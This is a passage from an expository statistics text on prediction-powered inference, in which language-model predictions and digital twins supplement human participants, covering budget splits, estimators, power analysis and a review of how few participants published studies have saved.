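Before a study with PPI can start, the researcher has to decide how many people to recruit and how many simulated responses to generate. The best mix depends on what each costs and on the PPI correlation, which nobody knows for a new text until some people have read it. In the mixed subjects design, Broska and colleagues therefore calculate the mix from the correlation and the two prices. In practice the design has five steps:

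1. In a pilot, a small number of people read the text and answer the question, and the model predicts each person's answer.
2. The researcher estimates the PPI correlation from the pilot.
3. The researcher chooses the mix that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget, or the cheapest mix that reaches a target power. (Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size.)
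4. The researcher collects the human responses and generates predictions for both samples with the same model and prompt.
5. The researcher computes the PPI++ estimate and its interval.

The sample workflow in van Loon and Kanopka's (2026) software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, uses a pilot of 100 people. A pilot of that size estimates the correlation only roughly. If the estimate is 0.35, its 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.51, so the predictions could raise the effective sample size by 3% to 35%.

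A pilot can also help improve the prompt. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking for the prompt with the highest correlation, but warns against overfitting it to a small pilot. If a researcher tries twenty prompts on the same 100 people, the best prompt's lead is partly due to luck. The researcher should then leave those 100 people out of the labelled sample, because their answers have influenced the predictions.

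### Splitting a budget

Let C be the cost of one human response and c the cost of one prediction. The people in the labelled sample need predictions too, so the total number of predictions is M = n + N. The variance of the PPI++ estimate of a mean can then be written as

Var(θ̂) = Var(Y) × [ (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M ].

Only human responses can average out the part of the variation that the predictions miss, which is why the first term depends on n. The part that they capture averages out over everyone with a prediction. For a budget of nC + Mc, the variance is smallest when

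M/n = √[ ρ²C / ((1 − ρ²)c) ].

Suppose the developer has $5,000 to estimate how many readers of the answer about colds end up with the false belief. A human response costs $5, a prediction costs $0.01, and the correlation between them is 0.35. Without predictions, the money would pay for 1,000 people. The best mix is 984 people and about 7,200 unlabelled profiles, which is as precise as 1,102 people without predictions. The exact split hardly matters, since 970 people and 14,000 unlabelled profiles still give an effective sample size of 1,095.

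| PPI correlation | People | Unlabelled profiles | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 991 | 3,500 | 1,023 |
| 0.35 | 984 | 7,200 | 1,102 |
| 0.5 | 975 | 11,600 | 1,267 |
| 0.7 | 958 | 20,000 | 1,800 |

Even at a correlation of 0.7, about 96% of the money goes to human participants, so an error in the pilot's estimate of the correlation has little effect on the split. If the developer planned for a correlation of 0.35 and the true value was 0.16, the study would be as precise as one with 1,006 human participants, compared with 1,012 for the best possible mix.

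The same formula gives the cheapest way to reach a fixed precision. Matching the precision of 1,000 people alone takes 892 people and about 6,600 unlabelled profiles, and costs $4,535. The developer saves $465, minus the cost of setting up the simulation.

The correlation needed to make predictions worth buying rises with their price. It must be above 0.09 if each prediction costs one cent and above 0.28 if each costs ten cents. At ten cents, with a correlation of 0.35, the $5,000 gives only as much precision as a study of 1,028 people. Predictions from digital twins could be expensive because their prompts are long. Arbour and colleagues used profiles of about 127,000 characters each.

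### Estimating the effect of a text

To learn whether rewriting the answer prevents the false belief, the developer needs to estimate an average treatment effect. Every reader has two potential outcomes, Y(1) after reading the rewritten answer and Y(0) after reading the original. The estimand is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

Reading one answer affects how a person responds to the other, so the developer shows each reader only one, chosen at random. The model can predict both outcomes, f(1) and f(0), for every profile.

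Van Loon and Kanopka derived their estimators for such experiments in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026), and released seven estimators in July 2026 as *mixedsubjects*, a free package for the statistics language R. All seven fit one formula:

τ̂ = [ Ȳ₁ − λ₁(f̄_L1 − f̄_U1) ] − [ Ȳ₀ − λ₀(f̄_L0 − f̄_U0) ].

Ȳ₁ is the mean response of the people who read the rewritten answer, f̄_L1 is the mean of f(1) for the same people, and f̄_U1 is the mean of f(1) in the unlabelled sample. The second bracket contains the same quantities for the original answer. Each bracket is the previous section's estimator of a mean, so a bias in the predictions cancels within it.

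The estimators differ in their weights and in whether the model makes one or two predictions per profile. The last three columns of the table come from the guide's budget example, which has the same prices and the same $5,000 budget.

| Estimator | Weights | Predictions per profile | People | Unlabelled profiles | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | λ₁ = λ₀ = 0 | none | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0595 |
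| GREG | λ₁ = λ₀ = 1 | one | 951 | 24,500 | 0.0443 |
| PPI++ | one tuned λ | one | 960 | 20,000 | 0.0439 |
| Doubly tuned (D-T) | λ₁ and λ₀ tuned separately | one | 960 | 20,000 | 0.0438 |
| Difference in predictions (DiP) | λ₁ = λ₀ = 1 | two | 960 | 10,000 | 0.0438 |
| DiP++ | one tuned λ | two | 970 | 7,500 | 0.0434 |
| Doubly tuned DiP | λ₁ and λ₀ tuned separately | two | 970 | 7,500 | 0.0431 |

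(In Mozer's terms, the estimator with weights of 1 is the difference estimator, not GREG.)

For the tuned estimators, the software splits the labelled sample in two, estimates the weights in each half and applies them to the other half. This procedure, called cross-fitting, prevents the small bias that tuning would otherwise introduce.

Separate weights help when the model predicts one condition better than the other. If the control group reads nothing, for example, the model may predict that group's beliefs fairly well from published surveys but predict reactions to a new text poorly. Suppose the correlation between predictions and outcomes is 0.5 in the control group and 0.1 in the treatment group, the predictions vary as much as the outcomes, and the unlabelled sample is very large. The best single weight is 0.3, which reduces the variance of the estimated effect by 9%. Separate weights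 of 0.5 and 0.1 reduce it by 13%.

Predicting both outcomes for each profile can help because people who are easily misled by one version are often easily misled by the other. With one prediction per profile, f̄_U1 and f̄_U0 come from different profiles. If one group happens to contain more gullible people, that difference adds noise to the estimated effect. With two predictions, each profile is compared with itself and its general gullibility largely cancels out. Suppose that f(1) and f(0) have the same variance, Var(f), and a correlation of r with each other. With K predictions for the unlabelled sample in total, the noise it contributes at weights of 1 is

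4 Var(f)/K with one prediction per profile,

4 Var(f)(1 − r)/K with two predictions per profile.

At equal cost, two predictions are therefore better whenever r is positive. In the guide's example, r was 0.52, which cuts this noise roughly in half. But when predictions are cheap, a researcher can buy so many that little of this noise remains, which is why switching from the doubly tuned estimator to its two-prediction version reduced the standard error only from 0.0438 to 0.0431.

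The best design in the table is as precise as a study of about 1,900 people without predictions, nearly twice as many as $5,000 would otherwise pay for. But van Loon and Kanopka made up the data to demonstrate the software, and they generated the predictions by adding noise to the outcomes. Their code implies that predictions and outcomes have a correlation of about 0.77 in the treatment group and 0.64 in the control group. If the correlation were 0.35 in both groups, the standard error would fall only from 0.0595 to about 0.057.

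The made-up data also have a flaw, because the code derives both of a person's predictions from the outcome in their assigned group. The predictions therefore depend on the assignment, whereas a real model would receive only the profile and the text. In these data, the expected value of the untuned DiP estimator is 0.135, although the true effect is 0.3. The guide's three DiP estimates lie between 0.15 and 0.19, while the other four range from 0.33 to 0.50. The flaw is in the example, not the estimators, but it shows how much the DiP estimators rely on predictions that are independent of the assignment.

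### How many people a test needs

Often the number of available profiles is fixed, for instance because the developer has a list of 10,000 panel members. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how many human responses a study then needs. Let n₀ be the number required for the target power without predictions. For a mean, the number required with N unlabelled profiles is the n that solves

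(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N) = 1/n₀.

When N is much larger than n, the solution is close to n₀(1 − ρ²), so predictions that explain a quarter of the variance reduce the number of human responses needed by about a quarter.

An example from Chen and colleagues fits the rule well. With 2,000 unlabelled patients, a study of average blood pressure needed 187 measurements without predictions. Predictions from age alone explained 22% of the variance and reduced this to 149. A machine-learning model that used more information explained 26% and reduced it to 142.

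The rule is far too optimistic when there are few unlabelled cases. Chen and colleagues' study of cell types would need 785 labels without predictions. Under the rule, predictions explaining 98% of the variance would reduce this to 16, but the full formula gave 306 because there were only 500 unlabelled cells. In their simulations, the gains levelled off once there were about 10 to 20 unlabelled cases for each labelled one. The formulas were least accurate with fewer than about 25 labels.

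A predictor's usual accuracy scores can also mislead a planner. Chen and colleagues compared three models for detecting melanoma in skin images, 1.8% of which showed a melanoma. The best model ranked images by risk clearly better than the worst (an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet the study needed 1,296 diagnoses with the best model, 1,299 with the worst and 1,334 with none, because all three models had a squared correlation below 0.05.

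For an experiment with two equally large groups, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of people per group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [ σ₁²(1 − ρ₁²) + σ₀²(1 − ρ₀²) ] / Δ²,

where Δ is the effect to detect, σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the outcome in the two groups, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the correlations within each group. If the false belief takes hold in 20% of readers of the original answer and 12% of readers of the rewritten one, the developer needs 326 people per group without predictions. With correlations of 0.35 and plenty of profiles, 286 are enough.

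Some outcomes allow a paired design, in which every participant responds to both texts. The gain then depends on how well the predicted differences between a person's two responses correlate with the actual differences. A model may be good at predicting who gives high ratings in general but bad at predicting which of two texts a person will prefer. A paired design makes little sense when the outcome is a false belief, because the first text would affect how people respond to the second.

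### Predictions for people already in the trial

Predictions can be useful in an experiment even without simulated participants. Suppose 500 of 1,000 participants read each version, and the group with the rewritten answer happens to include more people who the model predicts are easily misled. The rewritten answer then looks worse than it is. The developer can correct for this imbalance by using the prediction as a covariate, like age or education.

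Arbour and colleagues argue that researchers need no new estimator for this. They can add the prediction to an ordinary regression of the outcome on the treatment. In its more flexible form, with a separate slope for each group, the estimated effect is

τ̂ = [ Ȳ₁ − β₁(f̄_L1 − f̄₁) ] − [ Ȳ₀ − β₀(f̄_L0 − f̄₀) ],

where f̄₁ and f̄₀ are the mean predictions for the two versions across everyone in the trial. This has the same form as the doubly tuned estimator, with the whole trial in place of the unlabelled sample. Each slope comes from regressing the outcomes on the predictions within one group.

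Like power tuning, the fitted slopes keep useless predictions from making the estimate worse, a property that Arbour and colleagues call "do no harm". A fixed weight of 1 lacks this property and, when predictions and outcomes have the same variance, makes the estimate worse if their correlation is below 0.5.

Arbour and colleagues demonstrated this on two experiments about default options, each with 600 people and a digital twin of every participant. In an organ donation experiment with a correlation of about 0.13, weights of 1 increased the variance by 36%, while regression reduced it by 2%. In a green energy experiment with a correlation of about 0.37, weights of 1 increased it by 8%, while regression reduced it by 14%. When they filled in each person's unobserved outcome with the twin's prediction and made no correction, the estimated effects were −0.28 and −0.20, compared with 0.04 and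 0.25 from the human data.

The predictions still have to differ between people. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, asked gpt-4o-mini which of 1,003 criminal defendants would reoffend, and it predicted that none would. They then showed the model two defendants at a time and asked which was more likely to reoffend. The model picked the defendant shown first slightly more often, so they asked about each pair in both orders. A defendant's score was the share of comparisons in which the model picked that defendant. Comparing every pair would have taken over a million queries, but comparing defendants only within groups of about 100 took 99,606 and cost $6.

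Arbour and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by using the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes", or by averaging 10 to 20 sampled answers. In a marketing data set, however, these estimates were overconfident and nearly useless, and asking the model for a number from 0 to 100 worked better.

Lowe and colleagues use the score in a second prediction step. For each participant i, they fit a model such as a random forest to the other participants, using the ordinary covariates and the language model's score. This gives two predicted outcomes for participant i, ŷ¹ with the treatment and ŷ⁰ without it. If p is the probability of treatment, they combine the two into

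m̂ = pŷ⁰ + (1 − p)ŷ¹

and subtract m̂ from the participant's actual outcome before comparing the groups. Since m̂ does not depend on the group to which participant i was assigned, subtracting it cannot bias the estimate, however bad the score is.

CALM, a method by Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, is meant for trials that also collect free text, such as answers to open-ended questions. It starts from augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), the doubly robust method from the missing-data literature, which already makes use of tabular covariates X such as age and education. CALM then adds a term for what the language model has learned from the text. For one version of the answer, this term is the average over all participants of

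(1 − T/e) × ω(X) × [ f − E(f | X) ],

where T is 1 for people who read that version and 0 for the others, and e is the probability of being assigned to it. The last factor removes whatever the tabular data could have predicted. The weight ω(X) is the slope of outcomes on predictions among people with the same covariates, so the predictions can count for more among the readers whom the model predicts well. The first factor averages zero because of the random assignment, so the term adds no bias. Ruan and colleagues prove that in large samples CALM is at least as precise as AIPW.

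CALM can also put a few participants' profiles and outcomes into the prompt as examples. In standard PPI this would be a mistake, because the predictions would depend on the outcomes under analysis. CALM therefore averages the predictions over several random sets of examples, which makes them behave like independent predictions in large samples. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) instead combines the standard AIPW estimate with several others, each using a different model's predictions of the outcome.

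### Choosing between extra profiles and a covariate

As Jessica Hullman points out, the PPI estimate from a mixed subjects design is centred on the same parameter as the estimate from people alone. Arbour and colleagues object that the design has the wrong estimand, because it treats predictions as additional participants and so averages over a population that is part human and part synthetic. That would be true if PPI simply pooled the data, but it does not. Pooling the 400 human responses from the earlier example (12% with the false belief) with its 10,000 simulated ones (21%) would give 20.7%, which describes no human population.

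The estimands also differ, though this difference is smaller. Arbour and colleagues mainly estimate the average effect among the people in the trial, for which extra profiles are irrelevant. A mixed subjects design estimates the average effect in the population that both the people and the profiles come from.

A covariate helps to estimate a single proportion, such as the share of readers whom the rewritten answer misleads, only if the researcher knows the covariate's average in the population. The researcher can estimate that average from extra profiles, so estimating a single proportion is the natural use of a mixed subjects design. The design also suits studies in which the outcome is expensive to measure. A developer might show the answer to 5,000 people but interview only 500 of them a week later, and the other 4,500 would be the unlabelled sample.

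For an average treatment effect, most of the gain in precision comes from using the predictions as a covariate. In the experiment with 500 readers per version, false-belief rates of 20% and 12%, and a correlation of 0.35 in each group, the plain difference in means has a standard error of 2.30 percentage points. The covariate lowers it to about 2.18, if the predicted risks under the two versions have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Unlimited extra profiles would lower it only to 2.16. Once the covariate has corrected the imbalance between the groups, the extra profiles can only show more clearly how the predicted effect varies across the population, so they add more when a text helps some readers and misleads others.

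The covariate is also cheaper, because two predictions for each of 1,000 participants cost $20 at a cent apiece and the developer doesn't have to find profiles that match the population. An earlier measurement of the same outcome may be an even better covariate. In an experiment with 5,000 users of an online platform, Arbour and colleagues found that a language model's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%, whereas the users' past behaviour reduced it by 15.5%. For the answer about colds, the developer could ask people about antibiotics before they read the answer, but this might draw their attention to the question.

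## How many human participants has the method saved?

In published studies that simulated people, PPI has added the equivalent of about 15% more human participants at best, and often almost none. With a 15% gain, a study planned for 100 people could use 87 instead. The one much larger gain, nearly 50%, came from an experiment on scientific papers, in which the language model read their abstracts.

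### The size of the gains

Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, to estimate how various factors influence people's choices. The effective sample size was at most 11,275 decisions. Putting these numbers into the formula for the effective sample size gives

10,000 / (1 − ρ² × 100,000/110,000) = 11,275,

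so ρ was about 0.35, the value in the running example. It took about 78 simulated decisions to do the work of one human decision. Even an unlimited number of them would have raised the effective sample size only to about 11,420.

Most surveys have fewer than 10,000 responses. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested PPI++ with 100 human responses. They used a US health survey in which about 8,500 people listed what they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and two questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, each with just under 700 respondents. One asked whether people's standard of living was better than their parents' had been at the same age. The other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions. The researchers hid all but 100 of the answers and tried to estimate the mean across all respondents.

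They simulated the answers in four ways. Two used only a prompt, which contained either the person's demographics and background or a persona that another model had written from the person's earlier answers. The other two used fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. The table shows how much each method added to the 100 human responses.

| Simulation method | Calorie intake | Standard of living | Supreme Court |
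|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics in the prompt | 6.1% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Persona based on earlier answers | 14.2% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier answers to the same survey | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on other survey questions | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Without correction, the simulated means differed from the true means by 7% to 181%. PPI++ reduced the error to between 2% and 8%, including the sampling error from 100 human responses. Power tuning was essential because, with λ fixed at 1, all twelve combinations were less precise than the human responses alone. In the worst case, 100 human responses combined with simulations were only as precise as 27 human responses alone. Giving the simulations full weight can also over-adjust a treatment effect when the simulated effects are only weakly related to the human ones. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*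 (2026) addresses this risk with smaller weights.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on real behaviour. The researchers simulated the participants of two completed trials aimed at raising COVID-19 vaccination. In the Swedish trial, 8,286 adults were in a control group or received one of five treatments, such as being paid 200 kronor (about $24) to get vaccinated, and official registers recorded who got vaccinated. The researchers gave each model a person's profile and treatment, and the model estimated how likely that person was to get vaccinated. They used 1,657 people as the labelled sample, 4,972 as the unlabelled sample and the other 1,657 as a pilot for fine-tuning.

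The gains in Sweden ranged from 0 to 15%, depending on the model, its training and the treatment. At the top of that range, the predictions were equivalent to about 250 extra participants. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced gains of 6 to 11% without fine-tuning, and four smaller models produced gains of 6 to 15% after fine-tuning on the pilot data.

The other trial took place in rural Ghana, where researchers assigned whole villages to a treatment. Some estimated gains were as high as 21%, but none was distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval for the PPI correlation excluded zero in only one of 51 combinations of treatment, model and training.

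### Lifelike twins can be useless

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines whether twins could make up the shortfall in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned participants. It uses Toubia and colleagues' questionnaire twins, which had scored 88% for accuracy, and reconstructs 12 two-condition experiments from the same data.

The required correlation is easy to work out. To make up for the missing tenth, the effective sample size with unlimited predictions has to reach the planned size:

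0.9 / (1 − ρ²) ≥ 1, so ρ ≥ √0.1 ≈ 0.32.

The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, and the median was 0.028. At the median, unlimited predictions would add the equivalent of less than one participant to a study of 1,000.

When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from the data, the twins never made up the shortfall at the experiments' real sizes. In a smaller design, with 114 of 128 planned participants, the twins appeared to make up the shortfall in 18% of the draws for the best experiment. Most of these successes were luck, because success required a correlation of 0.33 and the correlation in the full data was only 0.26. In the draws that appeared to succeed, the variance fell by 2.9%, but making up the shortfall required a fall of about 11%.

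These correlations compare people only with others in the same condition. If a treatment raises both the human and the simulated responses, the two will correlate across the whole experiment even if the twins contain no information about individuals. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted each condition's mean from both sets of responses before calculating the correlation. Five of the experiments show how little it has to do with getting the effect right (effects are in standard deviations):

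| Experiment | Human effect | Twin effect | Correlation | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an outcome as a loss or a gain | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Asking for a selling price or a buying price | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 | 0.5% |
| Mentioning a high or a low number before an estimate | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Judging a policy that favours one's own side or the other | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 3.0% |
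| Giving a benefit as a percentage or a number of lives | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 7.2% |

In the experiment on losses and gains, the twins reproduced the human effect fairly well but would save no human participants. In the experiment on percentages and numbers of lives, the twins' effect had the wrong sign, but they were more useful than in any other experiment.

Suppose the twins' answers about losses and gains were shuffled at random among the people who saw the same version. The averages, the spread and the estimated effect would stay the same, so any test that compares only these would give the same result. But the answers would no longer be matched to the people they were meant to predict, so they couldn't show whether the labelled sample contains too many easily swayed people, and PPI++ would gain nothing from them.

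In the other studies too, a less accurate method could produce a larger gain. The persona method's estimate of calorie intake was 82% off before correction, but the method produced the largest gain, 14%. The model fine-tuned on the same survey was only 7% off and gained 3%. In Sweden, GPT-4o's estimates of vaccination rates were off by 10 to 16 percentage points, but it still gained at least 6%. Models trained on other vaccination studies and then on the pilot came within about 6 points of the true rates but gained at most 3%.

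This makes much of the published evidence about simulated participants hard to use for planning, because researchers cannot infer how many human participants a model could save from the fact that it reproduced an average or a treatment effect.

### Information that the analysis does not already use

The Swedish gains came mostly from four questions about attitudes to vaccination, which were part of each person's profile. The trial's regression already adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex, region, education and income, so a model's prediction based only on these adds nothing. The attitude questions could add information because the regression did not include them.

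Batistoni and colleagues also fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the four questions, using the same pilot, and substituted its predictions for the language models'. The gains were 9 to 15%, within 3 percentage points of the best language model's for every treatment, so a language model was not needed to exploit the questions. Across all 85 combinations of treatment, model and training in Sweden, the effective sample size formula predicted the realised gain almost exactly from the correlation, regardless of how the predictions were produced.

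In Ghana, vaccination varied more between villages than within them, and the profiles did not show which villages would take up the offer. Models trained on the pilot learned to link the name of each village in it to a vaccination rate, which was little help in predicting vaccination in other villages.

Changing where the human participants came from would have helped far more. The labelled participants came from 45 villages, and spreading the same number across 134 typically reduced the standard error by 39%, which is as good as having 2.7 times as many participants. A researcher who is short of money should probably look for an improvement like this before trying simulation.

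A model sometimes fails to use relevant information it has been given. In the survey question about the Supreme Court, the profiles included party affiliation, which had a correlation of 0.51 with people's answers. By the effective sample size formula, party affiliation alone could have added the equivalent of about 28 people to the 100, but the best simulation added the equivalent of fewer than three.

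Part of the loss may come from Krsteski and colleagues having the models produce one answer per person, with some randomness, rather than recording the probability of each answer. Batistoni and colleagues tested the effect of this in Sweden. When they replaced each probability with a yes or no drawn at random from it, the average gain of the pilot-trained models fell from 10% to 2%. Someone with a 60% chance of being vaccinated and someone with a 90% chance often get the same drawn answer, which removes much of the information about who is more likely to be vaccinated.

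Language models have a clearer advantage when the information is in text that a regression can't process. Lowe and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which journals had made randomly chosen papers free to read, to see whether this increased citations. The original data contained only four facts about each paper, such as its length and number of authors. Lowe and colleagues gave gpt-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of two papers at a time and asked which would be cited more often and which was better on ten qualities, including writing and the importance of the contribution.

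Adding these scores improved the precision for all five journals in the analysis. For *Science*, with 393 papers, the improvement was equivalent to having nearly 50% more papers, and the queries cost $23. In two other trials, Lowe and colleagues had only tables of characteristics, with no text. The model's predictions gave no gain for reoffending and a 3% gain for algebra scores. The algebra students had taken a similar test before the course, so the analysis already had a very good predictor.

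Simulated readers should not be expected to achieve 50%, because an abstract gives much more information about a paper than a short profile gives about a person. The papers also date from 2007, so the model may have learned during training which of them became famous. Lowe and colleagues checked for this and found that the ten quality scores were more useful than the direct prediction of citations. When they asked the model where to submit the *Science* papers, it suggested *Science* only when they offered it as an option. These results are some evidence against plain recall, but the model could have learned a paper's reputation without learning its journal, and that reputation could raise the paper's score for "meaningful contributions". The gain might be smaller for new papers.

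For people, the closest equivalent to an abstract would be an interview or an open-ended answer, and Batistoni and colleagues recommend trying these. The diet survey offers some support, since personas based on people's earlier reports of what they ate more than doubled the gain from background characteristics. But more text alone isn't enough. Toubia and colleagues' twins drew on more than 500 answers per person, few of which had any obvious connection with the 12 experiments. For the chatbot's answer about colds, a few sentences on how someone treated their last cold would probably be more useful than another hundred personality questions.

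### The limits of predicting individuals

Better models and prompts could raise the correlation, but Hullman and colleagues argue that human behaviour limits how high it can go. Many people do not have a coherent set of political views, so their opinion on one issue is a poor predictor of their opinion on another. People also answer the same question differently on different days, and a profile cannot predict changes in mood.

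This second limit is less severe than it sounds. Suppose that the same people answer a question twice and the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.6. If each answer is a stable opinion plus random noise, a perfect prediction of everyone's stable opinion would have a correlation of √0.6 = 0.77 with one set of answers. The effective sample size could then reach

n / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5n,

a gain of 150%. For questions about reasonably stable opinions, inconsistency therefore can't explain why the gains have stopped at about 15%. Either the profiles lack the relevant facts or the models don't make good use of them.

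Reactions to a particular text may be harder to predict than opinions. How strongly someone responds to the wording of a choice might depend on what they happen to notice that day, which would leave little stable to predict. This could explain the low correlations in most of the 12 twin experiments, but it's also possible that a better model could predict more from the same profiles. Nobody has yet measured how predictable such reactions are. Hullman and colleagues call for research on this, because without it researchers can't know how much predictions could still improve.

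They also attribute part of the shortfall to the statistical methods, but better methods would probably help little when the goal is to estimate a mean and λ is already at its best value.

### Human responses used for training

Fine-tuning a model on people's responses can improve its predictions, but those responses cannot then be used in the labelled sample that corrects the predictions. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 responses to the diet survey between the two uses. The error was smallest with 200 responses for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. Using more for fine-tuning increased the gain from the predictions, but the gain averaged only 1.2% when at least 600 responses went to fine-tuning. They recommend reserving most human responses for the correction.

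The paper's figures seem to support a stronger conclusion, that using all 1,000 responses directly would have been much better than fine-tuning on some of them. The gain is a percentage of the responses left for the correction. It averaged 0.3% when at most 200 responses went to fine-tuning, which would make the remaining 800 worth about 802. The comparison did not include using all 1,000 directly.

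The same applies in Sweden, where fine-tuning on the 1,657 people in the pilot increased the effective size of the labelled sample by up to 15%, but adding them to that sample would have doubled it. Wang and colleagues rightly say that when researchers count a study's participants, they should include everyone whose responses they used to choose or tune a simulation. Fine-tuning makes sense mainly when the responses already exist for another reason and can't serve as labels, for example because they come from an earlier survey with different questions.

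### Why not use the human responses alone?

Hullman and colleagues raise the obvious objection that measuring a model's bias reliably takes a fair number of human responses, and researchers who already have those responses might be just as happy to use them alone.

The human responses would often be enough to answer the research question on their own. But PPI++ uses the same responses to measure the predictions' bias and to answer the question, and with a reasonable sample size, the predictions can improve the estimate's precision but not reduce it. So the answer to the objection depends on whether the added precision justifies producing the predictions.

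In the moral dilemmas, the model had to make 110,000 predictions, including those for the 10,000 decisions that people had made. At one cent each, the predictions would cost $1,100. They would replace 1,275 human decisions, which saves money if a human decision costs more than 86 cents. A typical survey response might cost several dollars, according to van Loon and Kanopka, though one respondent can make several decisions. The table uses the same gain and ratio of predictions to responses for studies of other sizes and prices.

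| Human responses | Saving at $5 per response | Saving at $100 per response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $53 | $1,264 |
| 1,000 | $528 | $12,640 |
| 10,000 | $5,275 | $126,400 |

These figures leave out the researcher's time. For a survey of 100 people at $5 each, the $53 saved wouldn't pay for an afternoon of writing prompts. The omission matters much less for a large study, or one in which every response requires a clinic visit or a long interview.

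They also assume that the profiles are free. That is realistic for basic demographics, which researchers can take from a census, but the largest gains required more than demographics. In Sweden, the unlabelled sample consisted of 4,972 people who had answered questions about vaccination. If collecting those answers had cost even $1 per person, the researchers would have spent about $5,000 to replace 250 participants, who would cost $1,250 at $5 each. Simulation saves money when a survey panel already has the relevant answers on file, or when measuring the outcome costs far more than collecting the profile.

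*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to using language models as judges alongside human raters, recommends against using a judge whose squared correlation with the raters is below 0.2. All the studies with simulated people fall below that threshold. The squared correlation was about 0.12 for the moral dilemmas, 0.13 for calorie intake and at most 0.15 for the pilot-trained models in Sweden. The threshold is too strict as a rule about cost, because cheap predictions can save more money than they cost at much lower correlations. It makes more sense as a rule about whether the gain is worth the extra complexity.

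A gain of 13% rarely changes a study's conclusion. It makes a confidence interval about 6% narrower and raises the power of a test from 80% to about 84%. Hullman and colleagues accept that many researchers won't find this worth the trouble, and see a better case for the method in high-stakes research on a limited budget, such as trials of health interventions.

Simulation should also have to outperform human responses combined with an ordinary regression, not just human responses alone. In 72 comparisons, Batistoni and colleagues tested fine-tuned language models against regressions fitted to the same training data. The language model was more accurate once and less accurate 26 times, and the other 45 comparisons showed no clear difference. A regression is also cheaper and easier to check, but it needs training data and can't take an interview as input. Lowe and colleagues expect language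 models to be most valuable in small studies with few other covariates and some text or images.

### Would newer models save more?

Many of these results come from older models, and newer ones might do better. Krsteski and colleagues used four small models from 2024, Lowe and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, and the twins in the 12 experiments ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

Wang and colleagues tested this with data from a 2020 study by Moore-Berg and colleagues, in which 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on warmth and on how "evolved and civilized" they were, then guessed how the other side would answer. Each side overestimated the other's hostility by 24 to 38 points. Wang and colleagues intended this as an easier test than the 12 experiments, because every profile included party affiliation, which bears directly on the answers. The table shows how far each model's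 estimates of these four gaps were from the human ones, and how well its predictions tracked individuals' answers.

| Model | Average error (points) | Average correlation | Approximate largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.8 | 0.190 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 0.222 | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.0 | 0.195 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.8 | 0.187 | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 0.017 | 0.0% |
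| Llama 4 Scout | 69.4 | 0.111 | 1.2% |

In all three model families, the newer model came closer to the human averages. The correlation rose slightly for GPT, rose from almost nothing for Llama and fell slightly for Qwen. GPT-5.4 halved its predecessor's error, but this would save only one or two more participants in every hundred.

Richer profiles did not reliably help either. With GPT-5.4, a summary of a person's many survey answers gave a smaller error than party affiliation alone (24 points compared with 26), but with Qwen3.8-27B it gave a larger one (29 compared with 24). This is weak evidence about savings, because the people with rich profiles had never answered these questions, so Wang and colleagues could only compare average simulated answers with the averages from a different sample.

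Stronger models than GPT-5.4 now exist, but none of the five studies tested them. They could help most where the profile contains information that older models failed to use, as with party affiliation and the Supreme Court, but they can't help much where it contains nothing relevant, as in the Ghanaian villages. A developer who wants to save participants in the study of the answer about colds would therefore do well to find out what the profiles reveal about people's beliefs about antibiotics before choosing a model.

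## When is the confidence interval wrong?

The PPI++ interval can be wrong if the two samples represent different people, the researcher tuned the model on the labelled sample, the responses depend on each other, there are too few responses, or the survey question doesn't measure the harm. Most of these faults leave the width of the interval unchanged or make it narrower, so the result looks at least as precise as it would without them. Weak predictions don't make the interval wrong in a large sample, but they save few participants.

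### Samples from different populations

PPI treats the difference between f̄_L and f̄_U as chance. If the samples come from different populations, part of the difference is real. Let θ_L be the true mean in the population behind the labelled sample, and let μ_L and μ_U be the mean predictions in the two populations. For a fixed λ,

E[θ̂_λ] = θ_L + λ(μ_U − μ_L).

The last term is zero only if the mean predictions match.

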